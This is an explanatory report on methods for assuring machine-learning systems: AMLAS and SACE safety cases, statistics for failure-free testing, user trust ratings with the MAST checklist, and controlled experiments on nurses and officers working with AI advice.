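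In stage 6, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model with less precision, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. Problems can also appear after release. Developers had applied AMLAS to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, but a hazard they hadn't foreseen emerged in use. The tool could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. This discovery led the developers to reconsider the hazard analysis from stage 1.

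Other teams have applied AMLAS to a tool that recommends sepsis treatment, a pedestrian emergency braking system and a wildfire alarm. These projects show that people can use the method in quite different fields, but not that it makes systems safer, since Paterson and colleagues report no comparison with teams that worked without it. The projects also leave some basic questions open, including how to set precise measures for safety requirements.

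### What component tests can support

The strength of a test result depends first on who had access to the data. AMLAS uses development data to build the model, internal test data to compare candidates, and verification data to test the model independently. Hawkins and colleagues insist on hiding the verification data from developers, because developers who know which image a model got wrong can tune the model to pass that image without fixing the wider fault. The higher the risk, the more separate verification should be from development. For a critical medical component, the verification data might come from different hospitals and the testers from another organisation.

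Robustness tests measure how performance changes as conditions get worse. Testers can blur, darken or rotate images and record where errors begin. For some models they can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that no change below a given size will alter the model's output for a particular image. Such a proof is stronger than any number of trials, but it covers only the images checked. It may also be hard to interpret, since the effect of small changes in pixel values reveals little about the effect of rain. The method still requires too much computation for many of the large networks used in industry.

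Test points can also miss narrow regions of failure. In one example from the AMLAS guidance, a network that predicts stopping distances is safe at every tested combination of weather values except three. The testers need more data around those three points to find out how far the failures extend.

Component tests can also compare a model with people. In a study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, and one of the eight specialists classed 20 urgent cases as routine. This supports a claim that the model makes this mistake less often than that specialist. It doesn't show how well a specialist and the model would perform together, because a specialist who sees the model's advice might catch its errors or accept them.

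### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose the testers find no failures at all. If the component fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers choose the failure rate they want to rule out, and then run enough tests that a component with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The number they need is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

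For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,995 after rounding up. So about 3,000 failure-free tests support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number of tests needed is roughly 3/*p*, which gives 300 for 1 in 100 and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. If all of the hospital's 50 staged failures were announced, they would support only the claim that fewer than about 6% of breakdowns go unannounced.

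Testers who allow for one failure need more tests, about 4,740, to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000, and they have to choose that plan before they start testing.

The formula requires independent tests, and video frames are not independent. If each approach to a stop sign produces 170 frames, 3,000 frames show only about 18 signs. Frames of the same sign share its position, its damage and the branch in front of it, so the detector is likely to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. If each sign counts as one test, 18 successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 15%, which is 150 times weaker than 1 in 1,000. Rotating one patient's X-ray a degree at a time to make 15 more images creates the same problem, although the extra images are useful for training and for testing rotation.

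The tests also have to resemble real use. Even after irrelevant signs are removed from the German images, the rest are on the right-hand side of the road, whereas in Britain they are mostly on the left. Suppose also that an overgrown hedge hides part of the sign in 2% of approaches on British roads, that the German images contain nothing similar, and that the detector misses 10% of those signs. These misses alone give a failure rate of 2 in 1,000, twice the supposed limit, even if the detector passed 3,000 independent tests in Germany.

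Testers deliberately fill AMLAS verification data with more difficult cases than occur in real use. This is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate on such data isn't the failure rate on the road. To estimate the road rate, the team can test a second, representative sample, or measure the failure rate in each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs. For example, if the detector misses 2% of signs in thick fog, and 1% of approaches take place in thick fog, fog accounts for 2 misses in 10,000 approaches.

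Choosing the best-performing version after testing causes a further error. If 20 versions of the detector each have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the developers may then present that version as better than the others. A fresh set of verification data guards against this, but only if the team doesn't keep testing new versions on it.

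### SACE and the claims about operators

A detector can meet all its requirements in a car that is still unsafe, so York has a companion method for the whole system in its surroundings, called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, the safety case from AMLAS fits inside the one from SACE. The current version, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, has eight stages:

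1. define what the system does by itself, and in what conditions
2. identify scenarios in which one of its decisions could cause harm
3. specify how it must behave to control those risks
4. turn this into requirements for each level of the design
5. justify the design
6. look for dangerous failures that the design itself could introduce
7. plan for operation outside the defined conditions
8. verify the requirements by testing, simulation or proof

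The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. It is supported by two narrower claims, that the system is safe within its defined conditions and that it remains safe if it leaves them. For the first, the team examines each decision by comparing the real situation, what the system perceives and the action it could choose. A self-driving car that overlooks a cyclist and enters a roundabout is an obvious danger. The comparison also reveals a less obvious one, where the car detects a cyclist who isn't there, stops without warning and is hit by the driver behind.

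Claims about operators come up at several points. In stage 1, the team must state which tasks people share with the system, including who monitors it and who steps in. A stage 3 requirement may also concern people, such as the requirement that an automatic insulin pump's alarms not unnecessarily distract intensive care nurses from other work.

Most of the claims about operators come in stage 7, because designers often plan for a person to take over when the system reaches its limits. The AMLAS guidance describes a pedestrian detector designed for daylight only, in a car that hands control back to the driver when the light fades. Limiting the detector to daylight therefore requires a claim about the driver. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering, during which a car travelling at 110 km/h covers more than a kilometre.

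The SACE guidance gives other reasons to doubt such claims. People are poor at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose skills they seldom use. They may also override a system that is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing, or be unsure who is in control. A safety case that includes "the operator will take over" therefore needs evidence from simulations or trials with operators.

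SACE is for systems that can make decisions without direct human control, so it treats people mainly as monitors and as a fallback. When a person and an AI work together more closely, the person is part of nearly every decision. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant changes the runway order unless the controller objects, so its safety case would have to include the claim that controllers notice an unsafe order and reject it in time. Tests of its neural network can show how often the network proposes an unsafe order, but they can't support that claim.

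Much of the testing in Stage 8 takes place in simulation, so the results are only as reliable as the simulator. The team has to justify that the simulator is realistic enough. For example, the digital twin of airspace used in air traffic research has its own assurance case.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, a 2009 report by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, had missed the danger. Most of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

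The main objection to safety cases is that they invite people to look for support for a conclusion they have already reached, and the review is the standard source for this objection. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias, a lack of guidance on building good arguments, and difficulty in expressing uncertainty among researchers' and practitioners' criticisms.

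The objection is persuasive because the format starts from the claim that the system is safe, and the people who fill it in often built the system and have a deadline. In the stop-sign example, the entry for DR1 describes the two cameras as comparable. An author who wants to finish the document has little reason to ask whether the cameras are comparable at dusk.

One reply is to write the counter-arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, into the safety case. Some are reasons the claim may be false, such as "the detector misses signs behind hedges". Others are reasons the evidence may not support the claim, such as "all the test images show signs on the right-hand side of the road". The team then has to answer each defeater with evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the defeater in the case for the decision-maker to see.

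Authors can also state their doubts about the evidence separately. In GSN, a small black square marks each point where they must justify their confidence. In the SACE patterns, for example, one appears beside the list of hazardous scenarios, because all the later reasoning depends on that list being complete. This makes doubts harder to hide, but somebody still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

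The third reply is independent challenge. Under SACE, someone who did not work on the design reviews it, and for a high-risk system the reviewer may have to come from another organisation. Outside assessors can also examine the finished safety case.

These replies are sensible, but they can become paperwork too. A team can list ten weak defeaters, answer them all and leave out the one that matters. Independence alone isn't enough either. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and the review criticised the company for failing to do that job properly. Reviewers who see only the documents that developers chose to write may share the developers' blind spots.

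An organisation could test whether a challenge works by planting errors. It could remove a known hazard from a copy of the safety case, or put near-duplicates into the test data, and count how many of the changes the reviewers notice. If they find only three out of ten, their approval of the real case deserves less weight.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

AMLAS is mainly for components that learn one task from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say it is not primarily concerned with large language models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the older methods are hard to apply to such models. Engineers traditionally write a specification, build to it and keep the approved design fixed, but developers of a general-purpose model discover many of its abilities only after training. Often there is no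 agreed right answer to test against, and the supplier may change the model without the user's consent.

Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for these conditions. Some claims concern what a model cannot do, such as help with a particular kind of attack. Others are comparative, for instance that the risk is no greater than under the existing process. Comparison is useful when there is no agreed right answer, but it requires measuring the existing process too. Lee and colleagues' case study concerns an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. To claim that the system is no worse than a panel of officials, the government would need to know how often panels disagree or make mistakes. Even then, the result would apply only to the system by itself, and officials might judge bids differently after seeing its scores.

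In 2025, York proposed the BIG Argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It applies the whole-system approach to AI ranging from narrow components to the most capable general-purpose models. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* lists it alongside AMLAS and SACE.

Lee and colleagues also want to link claims to live measurements, so that the safety case changes when the system does. This addresses a weakness in the older approach, where 3,000 tests without a failure are evidence about only one version of a model. If the supplier updates the model every month, repeating the full test each time takes 36,000 tests a year. A team could run fewer with good evidence that the new version behaves like the old one, but it first has to know that the version has changed. A hospital that buys a tool built on someone else's language model should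 therefore have a contract that requires notice of every update.

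## Users' ratings of a prototype against a trustworthiness checklist

Designers can have users try a prototype, or watch a demonstration of one, and then rate it against a checklist. This gathers opinions from more users than an expert review, which may include only one, or a component test, which needs none. A session takes little more than an hour per person. The ratings cover things that no test of the model can measure, such as whether users can tell where an answer came from.

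### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards for trustworthy reports by human analysts in US intelligence agencies. For example, analysts must describe how good their sources are and distinguish evidence from assumptions. In 2019 a public-private team turned these standards into a checklist for AI systems, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) presents MAST as a way to hold software to similar standards and show developers what to improve.

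The examples in the table come from READIT (Reporting Assistant for Defense and Intelligence Tasks), a research prototype that groups news reports by topic and summarises them for intelligence analysts.

| Criterion | What the user rates | READIT feature meant to earn a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | How well the system identifies the sources and methods behind a result | Pages describing the documents, the training data and possible biases |
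| Uncertainty | How well it indicates and explains the uncertainty of a result | Numerical scores for how closely topics are related |
| Distinguishing | How well it separates its own results from the underlying data | Access to the original report behind each summary |
| Analysis of alternatives | How well it identifies other plausible results | An option to reorder a chart so that related topics appear together |
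| Customer relevance | How well it gives users information and insight | Filters by place and topic |
| Logic | How well it helps users understand how it reached a result | An account of how it prepares and groups the documents |
| Change | How well it relates a result to earlier work on the topic | Details of similar searches by other agencies |
| Accuracy | How accurate its judgements are, given the information available | The developers' test results, and full documents for checking summaries |
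| Visualisation | How well its graphics clarify the analysis | An interactive bubble chart, similarity chart and timeline |

Users rate each of the nine criteria as 1 (poor), 2 (fair), 3 (good) or 4 (excellent), so totals range from 9 to 36. Blasch and colleagues originally used a scale of 0 to 3, so published totals are directly comparable only if they use the same scale. A total of 18 is an average rating of "good" on the old scale but "fair" on the new one.

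A total can also hide a serious weakness. A tool rated "poor" for accuracy and "excellent" for everything else scores 33, which is higher than the 27 for a tool rated "good" throughout. Designers should look at all nine ratings, and probably set a minimum for the ones that matter most.

### PADTHAI-MM, from an idea to a working prototype

A team can use MAST just to grade a system it has already built. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a design method in which the team sets target ratings before it designs anything. The name stands for "Principles-based Approach for Designing Trustworthy, Human-centered AI using MAST Methodology". The method has nine steps and a preliminary Step 0.

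| Step | What the team does | What happened with READIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Recognise an opportunity | Interviews and surveys people about their work and its difficulties | Chose the monitoring of social media for security threats |
| 1. Set functional goals | Breaks the work into tasks, and decides what the AI should do and how many errors are tolerable | Find relevant posts, rank them by influence, summarise them |
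| 2. Set MAST targets | Decides how much each criterion matters, and sets a target for each and for the total | "Excellent" throughout for a full version, "fair" for a basic one |
| 3. Generate features | Lists possible features and estimates the ratings they would earn | One member drafted features and ratings, and the team then agreed on them |
| 4. Make mock-ups | Combines compatible features into sketches or storyboards of a whole system | Mock-ups of both versions |
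| **5. Evaluate the mock-ups** | Has people from outside the team rate them | 43 people from an online panel watched a walk-through |
| 6. Decide what to do next | Selects designs to build, rework or discard | Replaced the original task and redesigned the tool |
| 7. Build working prototypes | Implements the core features | Built both versions of READIT 2.0 |
| **8. Evaluate the working prototypes** | Has likely users do realistic tasks and rate the system | 23 intelligence analysts took part |
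| 9. Iterate or implement | Compares the results with the targets from Steps 1 and 2 | Stopped, because the aim was research |

The team evaluates prototypes at Steps 5 and 8, but the method has no separate step for final validation. Once a prototype meets its targets, the team and its stakeholders plan how to finish and install it, and Cohen and colleagues leave that work outside the method. They also warn that an early prototype can work better than the finished system, so a good result at Step 8 doesn't guarantee that the finished system will do as well.

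To test the method, the team made two versions of READIT, a full one with features for all nine criteria and a basic one with only what a user needed to do the task. At Step 5, 17 people saw a walk-through of the full version and 26 saw the basic one. They imagined being analysts but couldn't use the tool. The full version got higher ratings on every criterion except customer relevance, and people trusted it more.

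The team dropped the design despite its favorable MAST ratings, because pilot participants and stakeholders doubted that it could become a credible working prototype for real analysts and there was no suitable set of social media posts to run it on. If the team had looked only at the ratings, it would have gone on to build the wrong tool. Instead, it switched to an existing set of fictional news reports about a terrorist plot.

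At Step 9, Cohen and colleagues concluded that READIT 2.0 had met its goals. But the target for the full version was "excellent" on every criterion, and the analysts' ratings averaged about 3.1 ("good"), with no criterion averaging above 3.3. The team seems to have judged success by the gap between the two versions, which is reasonable in research. A team deciding whether to install a system would need to enforce the target or explain why it had accepted less.

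### The validation study

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested MAST with working prototypes and people who do similar work for a living. They asked whether users would rate a design that followed the checklist higher than one that didn't, and whether the ratings would correlate with trust. They also measured how well the participants did the work. Two of MAST's creators, Blasch and Sung, were on the team.

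One prototype, Facewise, simulates an identity check at an airport. The officer compares an ID photo with a photo supposedly taken at the checkpoint and makes an initial judgement. The officer then sees the result from a face-matching model and makes the final decision. The basic version shows only whether the model found a match. The full version adds a confidence score, a check of the ID's expiry date, warnings about uncertain cases and a page of details about the model.

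The researchers recruited 152 Transportation Security Officers at three US airports and excluded six for very slow or very inaccurate work. That left 146, with 73 using each version. The officers judged 80 pairs of photos, and knew the matcher could be wrong but not how often.

The other prototype was READIT 2.0. Of 25 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security, 23 finished, 11 with the full version and 12 with the basic one. They had about an hour to find the terrorist plot in the news reports, some of which were false leads, and write 250 words on it. Two researchers scored each account from 1 to 5 on how fully it described the real plot and avoided the false leads.

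Afterwards everyone filled in MAST and two trust questionnaires. The Jian et al. (2000) questionnaire has 12 statements about trust in general, some of them negative, such as "The system looks deceptive". The Chancey et al. (2017) questionnaire has 15, all positive, about the system's purpose, process and performance. Questions on risk, benefit, credibility, usability and engagement brought the total to 68 items per person.

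In the table, *p* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05.

| Measure | Facewise, full | Facewise, basic | *p* | READIT, full | READIT, basic | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | < 0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Trust, Jian (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
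| Trust, Chancey (1–7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 |
| Average response time, seconds | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.010 | 274 | 214 | 0.137 |
| Accuracy (Facewise) or report score (READIT) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.097 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 |

The MAST totals differed clearly between the two versions of both tools. The full version of Facewise scored higher on all nine criteria, and the full version of READIT scored higher on six. Usability and engagement were about equal, so the difference in ratings probably wasn't because one version was more pleasant to use.

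Higher MAST totals also went with higher trust. Among the officers, each extra point on MAST went with about 0.1 of a point more trust on the Jian scale. MAST scores accounted for 31% of the variation in trust among the officers and 58% among the analysts. Some of this link is unsurprising, because the same person gave both ratings in one sitting, and people who like a system tend to rate it higher on everything. Salehi and colleagues found that MAST behaved much like an average of trust, credibility and benefit, minus perceived risk. It may therefore measure a general good impression more than nine separate qualities.

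The researchers used MAST both to design the versions and to compare them, which invites the objection that the ratings were self-serving. Salehi and colleagues reply that the raters had no part in the design or in developing the checklist. That answers the objection, but the rating form is also a problem, because each question came with a description of what the version did or didn't offer. For the basic version's rating on alternatives, the description included the words "READIT is not able to show alternative results". The analysts then gave that version 1.25, the lowest rating in the study.

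The full version scored 2.91 on that criterion for being able to reorder a chart. The intelligence standard behind the criterion calls for rival explanations and their likelihood, and a reordered chart provides neither. The ratings therefore show that users recognised the features the designers had added, but they are much weaker evidence that those features met the standard.

### Accuracy, and what 23 analysts can show

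Officers with the full version of Facewise were right on 77% of pairs and those with the basic version on 75%, a difference of between one and two pairs out of 80. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a loss of about half a percentage point to a gain of about four and a half. The study therefore didn't show better joint performance, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Officers with the full version also took about two seconds longer on each pair.

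It is also unclear whether Facewise helped, because no group worked without it. A rough calculation gives little reason to think it did. The matcher was right on about 95% of its original test data but only about 56% of the hard pairs, many of which came from a database of siblings. If 40 of the 80 pairs were hard and the other 40 were as easy as the test data, the matcher alone would have got about 75% right, much the same as the officers working with it.

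The READIT result is far more uncertain. Analysts with the full version wrote slightly worse accounts on average, but the 95% interval runs from about two points worse to one point better on a five-point scale, which is compatible with almost any practical conclusion. The scoring was also rough, since the two researchers agreed on only 17 of the 23 accounts (74%) and used the lower score for the rest.

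A study would need nearly 200 analysts in each group to reliably detect a real difference of half a point with this much variation between people. It would need only about 20 per group to detect a five-point gap in the MAST total. The same experiment can therefore have enough analysts to compare ratings but far too few to compare results.

READIT does not settle the question of trust either. The full version scored higher on both questionnaires, but with so few people, gaps of that size could easily arise by chance. The only significant trust result was on the purpose part of the Chancey questionnaire, where the full version scored 4.09 against 2.77 (*p* = 0.013). That is encouraging, but it is one of five trust scores and would narrowly miss a significance threshold adjusted for five tests.

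In pilot tests, people who weren't analysts thought the size of a bubble on the topic chart showed how important a topic was, when it showed how often the topic came up. That mistake could badly mislead someone looking for a hidden plot. The team explained the chart in its introductory video but didn't check whether the analysts had understood it. The bubble chart was among the biggest differences between the versions and helped the full version meet several criteria, so a feature that raises the MAST score may also lower the quality of the work.

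### Was the extra trust warranted?

Officers trusted the full version of Facewise more, at least on the Jian questionnaire. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and researchers typically test this by changing the trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on the system. The Facewise experiment changed the information on the screen but not the matcher, so it does not show whether the extra trust was warranted.

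Both versions were therefore equally poor on hard pairs. On 40 of these pairs, an officer who always followed the matcher would get about 22 right, compared with about 20 by tossing a coin. The officers still rated the full version higher for accuracy, 2.82 against 2.42 (*p* = 0.005). They were unlikely to have seen a difference in the matcher, so they were probably responding to the confidence scores and the details page. That page gave the matcher's performance on its training data, which was a poor guide to its performance on siblings.

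The full version's confidence score could have made the whole system more trustworthy by showing officers when to ignore the matcher. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that such scores can help people adjust their trust from case to case. But they added that better joint decisions may depend on whether the person knows something that makes up for the AI's errors. Officers in Facewise were often unlikely to have such knowledge. The researchers had picked the hard pairs because people in a pilot study tended to get them wrong, and the matcher was bad at them too, so an officer who learned that the matcher was unsure about two brothers would still have to tell them apart.

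Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether trust matched performance. A follow-up could give officers either a good matcher or a poor one, each with the full or the basic screen. If the extra information helps officers judge the system, it should raise their trust in the good matcher and lower it in the poor one. If it raises trust in both, the full screen is persuading officers without helping them judge the system.

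Undeserved trust can be deadly. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for people who test military systems, describes how US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three allied airmen. The operators had time to see that the targets weren't missiles and to stop the attack, but their training had taught them to trust the system, though there were many other causes. Razin and Alexander conclude that designers shouldn't simply maximise trust, and that testers should measure both trust and trustworthiness.

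The choice of questionnaire also affects the result. The officers' extra trust was statistically significant on the Jian scale but not on the Chancey scale, and Salehi and colleagues suspect that the Jian scale's negative statements caused the difference. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 published trust surveys, of very uneven quality. A supplier who could pick the survey after seeing the results would have a good chance of finding a flattering one, so the choice belongs in the test plan.

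### Ratings and real decisions

An older experiment shows that ratings can badly mislead designers choosing between two versions. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photos of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given level. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its judgements either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

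In one test, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, which is a proxy task, a convenient substitute for the real one. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, and 62% said they would prefer that version for judging fat content. In another test, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations, and 63% instead preferred the version that listed ingredients.

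People preferred the version that listed ingredients, but it left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Overall accuracy was about the same with either explanation, but when the AI was wrong, people were right 48% of the time with the lists of ingredients and 63% with the similar meals. A team that relied on the ratings from the real task would have picked the lists. Both results held up when the researchers repeated the experiments.

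Step 5 of PADTHAI-MM is much like a proxy task, because the raters watch a tool and imagine using it. Buçinca and colleagues' task involved meals, which is very different from intelligence work, and their participants were online workers with no special training. Still, their result is a good reason to treat a preference between mock-ups as provisional until people have done the actual job with both.

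Later research on AI-assisted work is more mixed. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an experiment in which experienced software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. It also cites a study of AI-generated plans in which the measure that best reduced over-reliance wasn't the one people found most helpful. However, *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) found that developers' ratings of their own performance and effort matched their measured performance about as well with AI as without it. People may be better at judging how a task went than how far to trust the tool.

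Trust ratings can also help predict behaviour. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people reported their trust in an AI assistant after each decision in a series. Those with high trust were more likely to accept wrong advice on the next problem, and those with low trust were more likely to reject good advice. A high rating may therefore be a warning, particularly if the system is known to be weak on some cases. However, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust, and recommends measuring reliance separately.

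### Using ratings at the prototype stage

Ratings are most useful for deciding what to change. READIT's place and topic filters were meant to improve customer relevance, but the full version scored 3.18 on that criterion and the basic version 3.17. The designers could ask a few analysts whether they had noticed the filters, then improve or remove them. The numerical scores for uncertainty also made no clear difference (2.91 against 2.42, *p* = 0.129). Analysts may not have known how to use these scores, since one was a word-frequency measure that means little to people outside text analysis.

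Cohen and colleagues also tried to work out which features of READIT had earned users' trust. They scored each feature by adding up the analysts' ratings on the checklist items it served, then compared the scores with the Chancey results. The strongest link was between trust in the system's purpose and the page describing the system and its data. This is a sensible way to generate ideas, but the analysts never rated the features one by one, and features that served the same items got the same score. To find out whether the page affects trust, the team would have to remove it for some users.

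Ratings are also more useful alongside a record of what people did. At Step 8, Cohen and colleagues encourage teams to measure how often users follow the AI's advice and how good their decisions are, and Razin and Alexander advise combining surveys with measures of behaviour. In both Facewise versions, officers give a judgement before and after seeing the matcher's verdict, so a designer can count how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing it. If the full version gets better ratings but causes more of these reversals, the designers know they have a problem while the screen is still easy to change.

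Final validation needs a pass mark related to results, and the study of MAST doesn't provide one. Analysts gave one version of READIT 27.8 and the other 19.9, but these scores don't show which group did better work. Users also can't rate properties hidden from them, such as a matcher's error rate on siblings. If a buyer adopted a rating as the pass mark, suppliers could reach it by improving the interface without improving the model.

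If nurses give a prototype of the hospital's warning tool 1.8 for uncertainty, the designers should find out what puzzles them about the alerts and try another wording. Even if nurses give the finished tool 3.8 on every criterion, the hospital still has to test it against the targets for timely alerts and false alarms.

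## Controlled experiments on people and AI working together

A controlled experiment can show whether people do a job better with an AI tool, whereas high ratings show that they like it. Researchers choose cases whose outcomes they already know. Participants judge some cases with the AI's advice and others without it, and the researchers check both sets of judgements against the outcomes.

In stronger versions of this design, the researchers also control the quality of the advice, making it right for some cases, vague for others and misleading for the rest. (The Facewise experiment, which found no clear gain in accuracy, varied the screen but not the advice.) They have to include misleading advice deliberately because a good tool is seldom wrong. Of every 1,000 patients on the hospital's wards, the imaginary warning tool misses two who go on to deteriorate. A nurse judging 100 randomly chosen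 patients would probably see neither of them, so the researchers would learn almost nothing about how nurses respond to a false all-clear.

If nurses judge a patient alone and then again with the tool's advice, they may improve just because they have looked twice. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the nurses into two groups. One group judges patients 1 to 6 with the tool and patients 7 to 12 without it, and the other group does the reverse. This gives the researchers judgements made with and without the tool for every patient, but no nurse sees the same patient twice.

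### Joint Activity Testing and the nurse study

Researchers at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing in 2020. According to Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, the method measures how people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases, and testers plot performance against challenge to look for brittleness, a point at which performance collapses. For example, a team might cope well with slightly wrong advice but fail badly when the advice gets a little worse.

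The largest published test concerned nurses. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published it in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each of them reviewed ten historical intensive care cases, using a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. There were four conditions:

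- no AI help
- an AI prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- AI annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients with an emergency and low ratings to the others.

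*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers expressed each change in concern as a percentage of the gap between the ratings that participants gave, without AI, to emergency and non-emergency patients. As an invented example, suppose that nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of 4 points. An improvement of 60% would then raise concern for an emergency patient by 2.4 points, from 7 to 9.4. A loss of 108% would lower it by 4.3 points, from 7 to 2.7, leaving the nurse slightly less worried about this patient than about a typical non-emergency patient.

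Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo's explanation is that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Annotations alone had the same kind of effect as predictions, but weaker. Designers worried about misleading predictions could therefore show the annotations without the percentage, though they would lose some of the benefit of correct predictions.

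The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. The nurses could have corrected it on these cases, but they misjudged them when the prediction was misleading. Further analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey, Rayo and Woods believe the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't attribute the errors to a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI.

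Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) sets out two minimum requirements that the three researchers draw from the study. Evaluators should measure people and AI together, and across the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak. In AI Frontiers, the researchers add that patching the faults a test reveals won't make a system safe by itself, because every test misses some faults and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather designers helped users recognise and recover from errors nobody predicted.

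The two requirements are well supported. The researchers' further claim that joint testing is currently the only reliable way to predict real-world effects is less well supported, because their article doesn't compare any tool's test results with its later record in use. They also report that every technology they have tested this way had significant vulnerabilities, which may well be true but leaves a buyer without an example of a pass. An organisation that uses the method still has to decide how large a loss it will tolerate, and on which cases.

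### What an average hides

Take +60% as the effect of a right prediction and −108% as the effect of a misleading one, which are the midpoints of the two ranges. If a share *q* of predictions is misleading and the rest are right, the average effect is

60 × (1 − *q*) − 108 × *q* = 60 − 168*q*

This is an illustration, not a result of the study, because the two figures come from the most correct and most misleading predictions, and many real predictions fall in between. If the tool misleads in 10% of cases, the average is +43%. The average stays positive until *q* reaches about 36%, so a tool that misled nurses on one patient in three would pass a test that required only an average improvement.

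The hospital's warning tool misleads in 10% of cases, nearly all of them false alarms. A false alarm takes up some of a nurse's time, whereas a missed patient may die. Yet the tool misses two patients in every 1,000, and getting both right would raise the average by only a third of a percentage point.

An average can also favour the wrong tool. Suppose that a second tool improves judgements by only 30% when it is right but worsens them by only 20% when it is misleading. If it misleads in 10% of cases, it improves judgements by 25% on average, compared with 43% for the first tool. The first tool has the higher average unless both mislead in more than about a quarter of cases, but a buyer worried mainly about missed emergencies might still choose the second.

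A hospital need not reject a warning tool because nurses perform worse when it errs. Suppose the tool flags 90% of deteriorating patients and nurses act on 95% of those alarms, but they rely on it so much that they spot only 10% of the patients it misses. The ward still catches about 86% of deteriorating patients, up from 60% before. The hospital could reasonably accept that trade-off and keep some of the old nursing rounds to protect patients who would be worse off with the tool. To make that decision, it needs separate results for cases where the tool's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

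### Are people and AI better together?

The wider literature mostly reports averages. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI to people alone, and also to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples.

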